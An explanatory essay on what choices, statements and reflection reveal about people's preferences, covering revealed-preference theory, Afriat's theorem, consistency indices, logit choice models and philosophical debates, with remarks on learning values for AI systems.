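# Revealed, stated and reflective preferences as evidence of what people value

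## What could show what a person values?

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee or a short commute above a large garden. The idea is central to economics and to much of psychology and moral philosophy. It now matters to artificial intelligence too, because engineers who train AI systems on human feedback want those systems to act on what people care about. Nobody can observe a ranking directly, so a learner, whether an economist, a doctor or a computer program, can only infer what matters to people from what they do, what they say and how they report feeling.

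Evidence about what a person values often conflicts, even within a single evening. If it didn't, working out those values would be a fairly technical problem.

### A man who watches videos until two

A man watches videos on his phone until two in the morning. When his sister asks about it, he says he would rather sleep. He enjoys the second hour less than he expected to. At the weekend he installs an app blocker that shuts the videos off at midnight.

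His watching is a choice, or a long series of small ones. An economist who concludes from it that he prefers videos to sleep has inferred a revealed preference. A preference inferred from what he told his sister is a stated preference. When he says he was dissatisfied with the second hour, he is reporting his well-being, meaning how the experience felt, and he can do that without ranking anything.

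The blocker is harder to classify. Installing it was a choice, just as watching was, so his choices conflict with one another even without considering what he said. But he installed it during the day, after several bad mornings, and that choice is probably the best available evidence of his reflective preference. A reflective preference is one that a person holds, or would hold, after getting relevant information and thinking carefully. His remark to his sister might express one, or he might just have been tired of the conversation.

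There is a small literature on people like him. *Bedtime procrastination* (Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues, 2014) gave that name to failing to go to bed at the intended time when nothing external prevents it, and reported a survey of 177 people. People mostly put off things they dislike, but *An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination* points out that sleep scores above average in self-reported enjoyment. A learner who concludes from the late nights that the man dislikes sleep is therefore probably wrong.

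Researchers disagree about what the late nights show. Kühnel, Syrek and Dreher (2018), in *Why Don't You Go to Bed on Time?*, followed 108 employees with daily questionnaires and attributed much of the delay to the body clock. They argued that some people are biologically inclined to late hours and that a lack of self-control is the wrong diagnosis. Kroese, Adriaanse and colleagues (2018) replied in a commentary that the problem is still one of self-regulation and that treating it as such helps in designing remedies. People's reasons for delaying also vary. *Relationship between Problematic Smartphone Use, Sleep Quality and Bedtime Procrastination* describes a qualitative study by Nauts and colleagues in which some people put off sleep deliberately, some did so without noticing, and others had planned the delay.

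A learner who sees only that a man's light goes off at two cannot tell whether he lost track of time or stayed up because he has decided that midnight to two are the only hours he gets to himself. An app blocker would suit him in the first case but be a nuisance in the second.

### Rankings and utility functions

A learner that reasons systematically about preferences usually represents them with a utility function, which gives each option a numerical score, higher for options the person prefers. Suppose that the man, thinking it over, ranks bed at midnight above one more video and then bed, and ranks that above watching until two. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent his ranking, and so do scores of 100, 2 and 1. The definition requires only that u(A) be greater than u(B) exactly when he prefers A to B, so any scores that keep the same order will do. Economists call such a utility function ordinal,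 because only the order of the scores has meaning. The second set of scores therefore doesn't show that he finds an early night fifty times better than one more video.

Finding out how much more he values one option than another takes more evidence, typically about gambles. If he were indifferent between one more video for certain and a coin toss between the early night and the late one, the single video would be halfway in value between the other two.

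A person's preferences fit a utility function, even an ordinal one, only if they are transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if he prefers A to B and B to C, he must prefer A to C. If he preferred C to A instead, A would need a higher score than itself. Completeness means that he can compare any two options, if only to call them equal. This is a demanding condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If she doesn't regard them as equally bad either, she has no ranking of the two.

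The word "utility" can also confuse readers because its meaning has changed. Economists once used it for pleasure, and thought that people chose whatever gave them more of it. In the early twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto argued that, since nobody could measure pleasure accurately, social scientists should study only the order of people's preferences. A high score on a modern utility function means only that the option ranks high in that order, and the person may not enjoy it.

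The word "preference" is also ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the same formal ranking can represent a disposition to choose one thing over another, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. There is a long-running dispute over whether a preference is a pattern of choice or a state of mind. The man with the phone is disposed to choose the videos, likes them less as the night goes on, and judges that he should be asleep.

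Even after a learner settles on one of these meanings and collects a great deal of behavioural data, too many utility functions will always fit the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible learner guesses that this person values apples more. But a utility function that assigns one to that exact sequence of purchases and zero to every other also fits the data perfectly, and it is useless for predicting the next trip to the shop. Preferring simpler explanations does not fully solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that such a rule cannot exclude the possibility that people act to *minimise* the satisfaction of their preferences. We reject this possibility for the man with the phone because of what we already assume about human beings, and no amount of viewing data would supply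 those assumptions.

### Prediction, welfare and values

The learner might be trying to find out what the man will choose next, what is good for him, or what he holds to be important. The second is his welfare, meaning how well his life goes for him, though philosophers disagree about what that consists in. The third is his values, which can include things that do nothing for his own welfare.

Economists have often used a single ranking of a person's preferences for several purposes. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised this in *Rational Fools* (1977). In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complains that economists give a person one ordering and then use it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe his actual behaviour. He asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" and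 adds that someone with no use for these distinctions must be a bit of a fool.

Smoking shows that a good prediction of what people will do can be a very poor guide to what is good for them, or to what most of them think they should do. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) used a national household survey to estimate that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. Of these, 67.7% wanted to quit, 53.3% had tried to within the past year, and only 8.8% had recently succeeded. A prediction that a given smoker would carry on smoking would therefore have been right about nine times in ten.

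This survey counted an unsuccessful attempt to quit only if the smoker had stopped for more than a day in order to quit, which is harder than telling an interviewer that you want to. But nearly a third of the smokers did not say that they wanted to stop, so a learner that assumed every smoker wanted to quit but couldn't would be wrong about many people.

Suppose a man on a modest salary gives a tenth of it to famine relief every year and goes without holidays to do so. His behaviour is easy to predict and matches what he holds to be important, but it does not show that giving makes his own life go better.

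Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment is meant to show that a donor can keep giving without getting anything out of it. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his test case, which concerns torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and helping them also helps you. If it leaves you no worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to act against it, that is commitment. On Sen's view, as Peter and Schmid summarise it in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), a person can act from commitment even when doing so leaves him worse off. Some donors surely do feel better for giving, but the bank transfer looks the same either way, so anyone trying to learn what a donor values would need other evidence of his motive.

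Sen also argued that the standard theory of rational choice has no room for committed action. The philosopher Dan Hausman, one of the contributors Peter and Schmid introduce, disagrees. He accepts that commitment matters but treats it as one influence among many on a person's all-things-considered ranking. On this view, the donor ranks giving above the holiday, partly out of duty, and acts on that ranking. Choice still follows ranking, but a ranking that includes the donor's sense of duty cannot also measure how well his life is going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that preferences cannot be strongly linked to both choice and welfare at the same time. That seems right, and Sen's critics can accept it without giving up their theory.

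### Good predictions of the wrong thing

This matters in practice because a learner that predicts behaviour well may still not serve people well. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their first example is a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody will take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without hesitating.

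Their formal model concerns an online platform that wants its users to be happy but sees only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to continue. It wants a certain number of items, which varies from session to session, and gains nothing from any beyond that. Every item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else.

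Suppose the man wants ten videos on an average night, each worth 1.5 to him, and the time each takes would be worth 1 to him as sleep. A wanted video then leaves him 0.5 better off, and an unwanted one leaves him 1 worse off. If p is the chance that any given video pulls him straight into the next, then in the model he watches an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted videos after he has had enough.

| Chance that a video pulls him into the next (p) | Average videos per session | Average net benefit to him |
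|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

When a platform raises p from 0 to 0.8, its sessions grow by 40%, and it may have forecast that growth exactly. But the man loses four fifths of what he used to get from an evening's viewing. Once p passes about 0.83, opening the app leaves him worse off, and because his forward-looking self foresees this, he stops opening it. Engagement therefore climbs and then falls to zero, and the last row never happens. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with users who announce that they are deleting their accounts, and who are often among the most engaged.

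But longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the videos improved so that he wanted fourteen of them, and none pulled him in against his will, the average session would again be fourteen videos long, but his benefit would be 7 instead of 1. A platform that looks only at session length cannot tell this improvement from the change that left him with a benefit of 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the forward-looking self's preferences are the person's actual ones. A reader who thinks the impulsive self's enjoyment should also count will find less harm in the table, although it would take a lot of enjoyment to offset the harm in the last row. They also make the generous assumption that the platform is designed only to make its users happy. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers a platform that profits from longer listening. A user puts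 on calm music to work by, and the platform then chooses whether to autoplay more of the same or a popular artist who will keep him listening longer but help his work less. To steer it back towards the calm music, he has to engage with the platform less often. A learner that took his reduced engagement at face value might well conclude that he had lost interest in music.

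## What can be learned from choices alone?

Choices reveal preferences only under some assumptions, and since the 1930s economists have tried to make as few as possible. The American economist Paul Samuelson began this work in 1938. In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry credit him with discovering that one can think about rational choice purely in terms of observable data, with no appeal to utility.

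This method still assumes that the person's preferences stay the same from one purchase to the next, and that she would always rather have more of a good than less. The other information it needs comes from prices, which show what else she could have bought.

### Two trips to the shop

Suppose rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. She could have bought 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans for $8. Someone who buys one bundle when another would have cost no more directly reveals a preference for the bundle she bought. Here the preference is strict, because the other bundle was cheaper and she could have bought extra rice with it.

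The next week rice costs $2 and beans cost $1, and she spends $10 on 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. Last week's bundle would now have cost her $8, so she has revealed the opposite preference. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules this out. It requires that a person who buys one bundle when she could afford a second, different one never buys the second when she could afford the first. No utility function fits both of this shopper's trips, because each bundle would need a higher score than the other. (Her behaviour is also odd in a more everyday way, since she buys more of each food in the week when it is dear.)

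A second shopper faces the same prices. She buys 4 kilos of rice and 3 of beans in the first week, then 3 of rice and 4 of beans in the second.

| Bundle | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First shopper, week 1: 2 rice, 4 beans | $10 | $8 |
| First shopper, week 2: 4 rice, 2 beans | $8 | $10 |
| Second shopper, week 1: 4 rice, 3 beans | $10 | $11 |
| Second shopper, week 2: 3 rice, 4 beans | $11 | $10 |

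The second shopper spent $10 each week, when the bundle she bought in the other week would have cost $11. She therefore never chose one bundle when she could have afforded the other. Her choices are consistent, but an observer can't tell from them which bundle she prefers.

The observer can still predict her next purchase within a narrow range. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) showed how to forecast demand from past purchases without assuming a particular formula for utility. Suppose both foods cost $1 in the third week and she has $7. She can now afford either of her earlier bundles, so whatever she buys must be at least as good as both. If she bought less than 3 kilos of beans, her new bundle would have cost under $10 in the first week, when she chose something else. If she bought more than 4, it would have cost under $10 in the second week, when she also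 chose something else. So, if her preferences haven't changed, she will buy between 3 and 4 kilos of each food.

### Chains of choices and Afriat's theorem

The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, which isn't enough to detect every inconsistency when there are three goods. Suppose a third shopper buys rice, beans and lentils, with quantities and prices listed in that order. At prices of $1, $2 and $3 per kilo, she buys 3, 0 and 2 kilos. At $3, $1 and $2, she buys 2, 3 and 0. At $2, $3 and $1, she buys 0, 2 and 3. She spends $9 every time. She could have had the second bundle for $8 on the first trip, the third bundle for $8 on the second trip, and the first bundle for $8 on the third trip. No two of these purchases contradict each other, because on each trip the other bundle she didn't choose would have cost $13, more than she spent. But together they rank the first bundle above the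 second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, which no utility function can represent.

Hendrik Houthakker dealt with such circles in 1950 by extending Samuelson's axiom to chains. If a person directly reveals that she prefers A to B, and B to C, she indirectly reveals that she prefers A to C. The version now in general use is Varian's generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It requires that if a person reveals, directly or through a chain, that she prefers A to B, then A costs at least as much as B at the prices at which she buys B. Unlike Houthakker's axiom, GARP allows a person to be indifferent between several bundles on the same budget.

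Sydney Afriat had already proved the central result, now known as Afriat's theorem, in 1967. In Varian's terms, the theorem is that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some increasing utility function gives every bundle the person bought at least as high a score as anything else she could have afforded at the time. The function has to be increasing because one that scored every bundle zero, as if the person were indifferent to everything, would fit any set of purchases.

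The theorem is useful in practice because the proof comes with a recipe. Give each trip t two numbers: a score u(t) for the bundle bought, and a positive number λ(t) for what an extra dollar was worth to the shopper on that trip. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when one can choose these numbers so that, for every pair of trips s and t,

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at the prices of trip t − amount spent on trip t).

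These are the Afriat inequalities. If bundle s would have cost $2 less than the shopper spent on trip t, its score must be lower than u(t) by at least the value of two dollars, or she would have bought it. If s would have cost $1 more, its score can exceed u(t) by at most the value of one dollar.

For the first shopper, the inequalities are u(2) ≤ u(1) − 2λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ(1) − 2λ(2), which is impossible when both λs are positive. For the second shopper, they are u(2) ≤ u(1) + λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) + λ(2). Setting both scores to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies both inequalities.

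The observer then builds a utility function for all possible bundles by taking, for any bundle x, the smallest value over all trips of u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of x at the prices of trip t − amount spent on trip t). For the second shopper this comes to

U = the smaller of (rice + 2 × beans − 10) and (2 × rice + beans − 10).

In the first week, the first bracket was zero or less for every bundle she could afford, so none of them could score above zero, and the bundle she bought scores exactly zero. The same is true of the second week and the second bracket.

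So two purchases are enough for a complete utility function, with a score for every combination of rice and beans. An observer shouldn't take it too literally, because the same purchases also fit functions that rank the two bundles differently. The inequalities still hold if u(1) is 0.5 instead of 0, in which case she prefers the first bundle, or if u(2) is 0.5 and u(1) is 0, in which case she prefers the second. The function's general shape is also partly an artefact of Afriat's recipe, which always produces a concave function, one on which averages of two equally good bundles are at least as good as either. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) test for GARP with straight budget lines like these, and they note in the technical appendix that if any utility function fits such data, nobody can reject the hypothesis that a well-behaved one does.

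### Measuring inconsistency

A person either satisfies GARP or violates it, and most people who make enough choices will violate it somewhere. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how badly they violate it. Computing the index involves shrinking every budget to the same fraction e of what the person spent, and counting a bundle as passed over only if she could have bought it with that smaller sum. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear (strictly, the upper limit of the values that work). Someone who satisfies GARP scores 1. The first shopper scores 0.8, because her two purchases contradict each other until each $10 budget has shrunk to $8.

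Researchers often read a score of 0.8 on the critical cost efficiency index as meaning that the person wasted 20% of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, finds at least 70 empirical papers that use the index and argues that this reading is mistaken. Waste implies that she could have been just as well off for less money. Her own utility function can't be the standard for judging that, because no utility function fits her choices.

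Perhaps waste just means paying too much for the same goods. Echenique gives an example in which a consumer spends the same amount, say $10, on each of two occasions. The first bundle would have cost $8 at the second set of prices, and the second would have cost $5 at the first set. The index is 0.8, because removing the milder contradiction is enough to make the choices consistent. But if the consumer had bought each bundle on the other occasion, the same goods would have cost $13 instead of $20, a saving of 35%.

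Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index and interpret it more carefully. A score of 0.8 means that, under every well-behaved utility function, the person could have reached the same utility for about 20% less on at least one occasion. It also means that, under some such function, she could not have saved materially more than that on any occasion. They also have a good reply to the swapping argument, though they don't present it as one. Suppose a family buys one unit each of two foods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. Swapping the purchases would have saved money, yet they satisfy GARP and would be reasonable if the second occasion was a festival.

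Echenique recommends Polisson and Quah's wording, from an earlier version of their note, so the dispute about waste is mostly about loose language elsewhere. His other objection is harder to answer. He imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of preferences. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8 because the index depends on the worst contradiction, and Alice's single lapse is as bad as any of Bob's. In another of his examples, the person with the less stable preferences gets the higher score. Rankings of people by consistency should therefore use more than one measure, as Echenique advises.

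### Could a random chooser pass?

A high score means little if a person choosing at random would have got one too. Suppose someone picked a point at random on each of the two budget lines in the rice and beans example. One third of the first line lies within the second budget, and one third of the second line lies within the first. They would contradict themselves only if both points fell in those thirds, which happens one time in nine, so they would pass the test as a utility maximiser eight times in nine.

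Economists call a test's ability to catch such people its power, which depends on the budgets. If only a shopper's income changed and prices never did, no pattern of spending could violate GARP, because she could never afford the more expensive bundle when she bought the cheaper one. Harbaugh and colleagues note a similar problem in early studies of household spending, where market prices varied too little for the tests to have much chance of rejecting rational choice. Experimenters can avoid this by setting the prices themselves and having each person choose from many budgets that cross. They usually also simulate random choosers on the same budgets, a check that Stephen Bronars introduced in 1987.

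Harbaugh and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 31 second graders (about seven years old), 42 sixth graders (about eleven) and 55 economics undergraduates. Each participant was given eleven lists of bundles of potato chip bags and juice boxes, and circled a favourite on each list. The experimenters then picked one list and gave the participant the bundle circled on it. In the results below, a choice counts as a violation if it conflicts with any of the person's other choices, so each person could have at most eleven violations. The random choosers in the last row pick each bundle as often as the real participants did.

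| Group | Average violations | Share with none | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random choosers | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

Even the seven-year-olds did far better than chance, and most of the improvement came by the age of eleven. The table also supports Echenique's warning about relying on the index, since the second graders had twice as many violations as the undergraduates but an average index only 0.01 lower.

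Harbaugh and colleagues first used economics graduate students and faculty as their adult subjects, before turning to undergraduates. The first group knew the theory and mainly wanted to avoid the embarrassment of violating it. Most of them picked the bundles at the ends of the lists because they knew that this would guarantee consistency. Their choices were therefore highly consistent but showed very little about how much they liked juice.

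Choi and colleagues ran a larger online test with 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 rounds, participants chose a position on a line on a graph, which determined how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The slope of the line set how many points they had to give up in one account to gain a point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid a quarter of a euro for each point in one of the two accounts, with each account equally likely to be chosen.

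The average index was 0.881. About 45% of the participants scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian suggested for what he called sentimental reasons, and 22.8% had no violations. The test had high statistical power. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers, who averaged 0.659, and all of them violated GARP. Younger, richer and more educated people were more consistent. Among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment captures a general ability to make good decisions.

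Choi and colleagues say that consistency is necessary for good decisions but not sufficient. A participant who put every point in the blue account, whatever the prices, would score a perfect 1 for consistency. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever blue was more expensive he would be giving up points for nothing. To catch this, they combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the colours were swapped, because the colours shouldn't matter. The average score fell to 0.733.

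Recent evidence casts some doubt on whether these scores reflect a general ability. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar 22-round experiment with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and compared the results with what the same people had spent on meat and vegetables over 24 months. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But the two scores were uncorrelated, so a person's consistency in the experiment did not help predict their consistency in the supermarket.

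The similar averages are misleading too. Chen and colleagues also compared each person's choices with a shuffled version of them, which kept her budgets the same but randomly reassigned among them the shares she spent on each good. By this test, 77% of the participants were approximately maximising utility in the experiment and only 23% in the supermarket. The 23% may be too low, since shuffling changes little for a shopper with very steady habits, who could therefore fail the test. Even so, an index of about 0.94 was evidently much easier to get in the supermarket than in the experiment.

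The missing correlation doesn't refute Choi and colleagues outright. In a larger set of supermarket records, people's scores for one pair of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with their scores for another pair. Scores this unstable could hardly correlate strongly with anything else. They may be unstable partly because shoppers' preferences change. Chen and colleagues found that their customers' tastes in spring differed from those in autumn and winter, with a shift from meat towards vegetables. A customer who likes fresh greens in April and pork in December can violate GARP over a year without making a mistake.

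### Choices that vary

Since people do not choose the same thing every time, economists often build the variation into the model. In a random utility model each option's score has a systematic part, V, and a random part that changes from one choice to the next, and the person picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. If the difference between the random parts follows a bell-shaped curve known as the logistic distribution, the chance of choosing A over B is

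P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(V(A) − V(B)))).

This is the logit formula. The number γ measures how sensitive the person's choices are to differences in V. At γ = 0 she chooses at random, and when γ is large she almost always picks the option with the higher V. If V is 3 for tea and 2 for coffee, and γ is 1, she chooses tea with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Choi and colleagues used a version of this formula to simulate participants who maximised a utility function imperfectly. Researchers also fit it to answers in survey choice experiments. Engineers fit it to people's comparisons of AI outputs when they train reward models, which score those outputs.

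With more than two options, the chance of choosing each one is proportional to exp(γV). If the café adds a second brand of tea that the customer can't tell from the first, the formula gives each tea 42% and coffee 16%. Coffee loses two fifths of its share, even though the customer effectively has the same choice as before. More elaborate models avoid this by allowing the random parts of similar options to be correlated.

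Unlike GARP, the logit formula recovers a magnitude from choices, but that magnitude is the product γ(V(A) − V(B)), not how much more the customer likes tea. The product is 1 if she chooses tea 73% of the time and 3 if she chooses it 95% of the time. Scores of 30 and 20 with γ = 0.1 also give 73%. So if one customer orders tea 73% of the time and her colleague 95%, we can't tell from their orders whether he cares three times as much about the difference, or cares exactly as much and pays more attention when he orders.

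Comparing gaps for the same person is safer, provided that γ stays the same across her choices, but the result still depends on the assumed distribution of the random part. Suppose she picks tea over coffee 73% of the time and tea over water 95% of the time. The second gap is about three times the first under the logit formula, but about 2.7 times if the random part follows a normal distribution. If she always picks tea over water, the data put no upper limit on that gap. Most people would always take $10 over $5 and $1,000 over $5, so these choices alone would not show that they cared more about the $1,000.

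What the model treats as random may also have a cause that the observer can't see. A customer who drinks tea on cold days and coffee on warm ones has firm preferences, but she looks indecisive to someone who records her orders without recording the weather.

### Strength of preference, and other people

Gambles like the video watcher's coin toss, the other standard way to measure strength of preference, work only if the person maximises expected utility, which means weighting each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. A person can satisfy GARP without maximising expected utility. For example, the participant who always backs the blue account satisfies GARP, but an expected-utility maximiser who liked money would not pay more for a blue point than for an equally promising red one.

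He is an extreme case, but milder ones are common. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2023) reanalysed three experiments on choice under risk with more than 1,000 participants each, including the Dutch one. Many people whose efficiency index was close to 1 were far from maximising expected utility, at least if one also assumes that they dislike risk. For these people, a scale of preference strength built from gambles would rest on a theory that their choices contradict.

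Comparisons between people need yet another assumption, even if everyone does maximise expected utility. Suppose a brother and sister both want the last ticket to a concert. An observer has fitted a utility function to each of them, and the ticket adds 10 to her score and 1 to his. If all the brother's scores were multiplied by 100, the ticket would add 100 to his score, but his function would still predict the same choices, including those between gambles.

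If they never have to trade his satisfaction against hers, their choices can't determine the exchange rate between the two scales, so the observer has to assume one. The observer could assume that the difference in satisfaction between the best and worst things that could happen to a person is the same for everyone, or that a dollar is worth the same to both of them. Under the second assumption, the ticket goes to whoever would pay more, which will often be whoever has more money.

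## When does a choice fail to show a preference?

Every method described so far assumes that shoppers know what they are buying, but often they don't. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will expect him to do it again, and will almost certainly be wrong.

In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) uses Sam's case to illustrate what philosophers of economics call the argument from belief, an objection to the view that people's preferences are just patterns in their choices.

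1. If preferences were only patterns of choice, a complete record of Sam's choices would be enough to establish his preferences.
2. But the same choice can come from different preferences, depending on what he believes. His spoonful fits a taste for wasabi if he knew what it was, and a taste for avocado if he didn't.
3. So a record of his choices isn't enough, and preferences must be something more than patterns in them.

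A defender of the view can reject the first premise by treating Sam's beliefs as part of the situation in which he chose, as Thoma (2020) does in *In defence of revealed preference theory*. On her account, an economist must describe the options in a way that fits the person's beliefs about them, and must mention any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the choice. Under such a description, Sam chose a spoonful of what he took to be avocado cream, which is consistent with avoiding wasabi ever after. His beliefs help to describe the options, but his preference is still only a matter of what he chooses.

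Beck objects that this brings motives back under another name. Sam would have refused the spoon if he had known about the wasabi, but he wouldn't have cared whether the spoon was steel or silver. In describing his choice, the economist has to mention the wasabi but can ignore the metal, and the obvious reason is that only the wasabi matters to Sam. Dan Hausman has a more practical complaint. Two men eat at the same pizzeria, one because he likes it best and the other because he wrongly believes that his favourite is closed. On Thoma's account they made different choices, although nobody watching them could tell.

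This dispute is partly about words. Thoma and her critics agree that an observer needs to know what Sam thought was on the spoon, which is what matters for learning from his choices.

### What the argument leaves standing

Beck notes that people use the name "revealed preference theory" for a research programme, a claim about evidence and a claim about what preferences are. The research programme is the work of Samuelson, Houthakker and Afriat on building utility functions from choices. The claim about evidence is that economists should consider only choices. The claim about preferences, which Beck calls behaviourism, is that an economist who ascribes a preference to someone is only describing how that person chooses. Behaviourism applies only to economists' technical use of "preference", so an economist can accept it and still mean a state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers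 red wine.

Sam's case counts against behaviourism. This weakens the claim about evidence, because behaviourism was a large part of the argument for that claim. If preferences are states of mind, economists have no obvious reason to ignore what people say about them. Sam's case doesn't affect the research programme, because Afriat's theorem is a mathematical result that holds whatever preferences are.

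### Can a pattern of choices explain a choice?

The argument from causality is the other standard objection to behaviourism. We might say that a woman ordered falafel because she prefers vegetarian food. If her preference is nothing more than her choosing such food, this means that she ordered it because she ordered it, and nothing can cause itself.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can show how a single choice fits into a wider pattern without giving its cause. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, quotes a similar thought from the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain even though the mapmaker worked only from the terrain. This is a real kind of explanation, but a limited one, because it leaves out why the pattern exists, just as a map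 leaves out why the hills are there.

Hausman proposes instead that preferences are "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because they rank options against each other, and subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them, so Sam's preference was about avocado. They are total because they take in everything the person finds relevant, including duty and manners as well as enjoyment. By "evaluations" Hausman means only rankings that influence choice, which may rest on a whim. Such a preference causes a choice together with the person's beliefs and the limits on what she can do, so neither argument counts against this view.

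People can also have preferences about outcomes they never get to choose between. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and that game theory shows why especially clearly. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give an example that can be adapted to two friends and two cafés. Both friends would rather meet at the good café than at the bad one, and would rather meet at either than miss each other. If one of them expects the other at the bad café, she goes there, which reveals that she prefers company to good coffee. But she chooses only where she herself goes, so none of her choices can reveal that she would rather they were both at the good café.

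Thoma counts hypothetical choices as well as actual ones, so on her view the friend prefers the good café if she would pick it when deciding for both of them. Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is a prediction rather than a choice, and that the prediction relies on how the friend is now disposed to choose if she comes to believe the decision is hers. By a preference, Hausman means a disposition that depends on a belief in this way.

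### Coffee one day, tea the next

Thoma's main argument for defining preference without reference to mental states uses an example from her own breakfast. Her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both drinks were available on both days. She prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to keep calm. An economist who lists the options as "coffee" and "tea" cannot fit a stable strict ranking to these choices. The economist has to describe the options in more detail, such as "tea on the day of a meeting". Soon the descriptions also have to include whether the milk is running low and whether Thoma wants to impress a tea drinker who is present.

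Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to options as detailed as these. A wish to stay calm explains the choice of tea, because that morning it outweighed a liking for coffee. She thinks the detailed ranking in the economist's model is better read as a summary of a person's choices, from which one can infer these simpler attitudes.

She also sees advantages in leaving psychology aside. One model can cover choices made from habit, impulse or long deliberation, and even the choices of rats and pigeons. Economists who use it don't have to commit to a particular theory of how people decide.

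Beck replies that a state of mind need not be conscious or resemble an everyday desire. According to functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. So whatever in Thoma leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings can count as her preference, and economists can still know just as little about how it works. Beck adds that this reading makes a utility function more informative. If the flatmate had watched her only on quiet days, a function that always scored coffee above tea would describe everything he had seen but be wrong about how she decides. This point is weaker against Thoma than against a stricter behaviourist, because the function would also be wrong about her hypothetical choices.

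Hausman points out that actual choices are no more finely described than desires. If she drinks tea on a quiet day because she has a sore throat, a flatmate who has allowed only for her meetings will still be surprised. Hausman concedes that his account is less general than Thoma's, because it covers only human preferences, while economists also ascribe preferences to animals and committees.

Beck and Hausman probably have the stronger argument about what preferences are, but Thoma is right about what an observer should look for. Knowing that a woman likes coffee and wants to be calm helps an observer predict what she will drink on a kind of morning nobody has seen yet. A list of her past mornings isn't enough to predict that on its own.

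### The last apple

Manners can also keep a choice from showing a preference. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a dinner guest who would like the last apple in the fruit basket but takes nothing, to be polite. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. So she chooses nothing over an apple when there is one apple, and an apple over nothing when there are two. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, but nobody would think her confused.

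People can also learn something from the options on offer. A customer who orders chicken when the only alternative is steak might switch to steak after seeing frogs' legs on the menu, because a kitchen that can cook frogs' legs can probably cook a steak well.

The natural fix is to treat taking the last apple as a different option from taking one of two, which makes the guest's choices consistent again. But an observer who may add any detail to an option's description can make any choices consistent. No two occasions are exactly alike, so if every detail counts, no option ever comes up twice. The observer has to know which details matter to the guest. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

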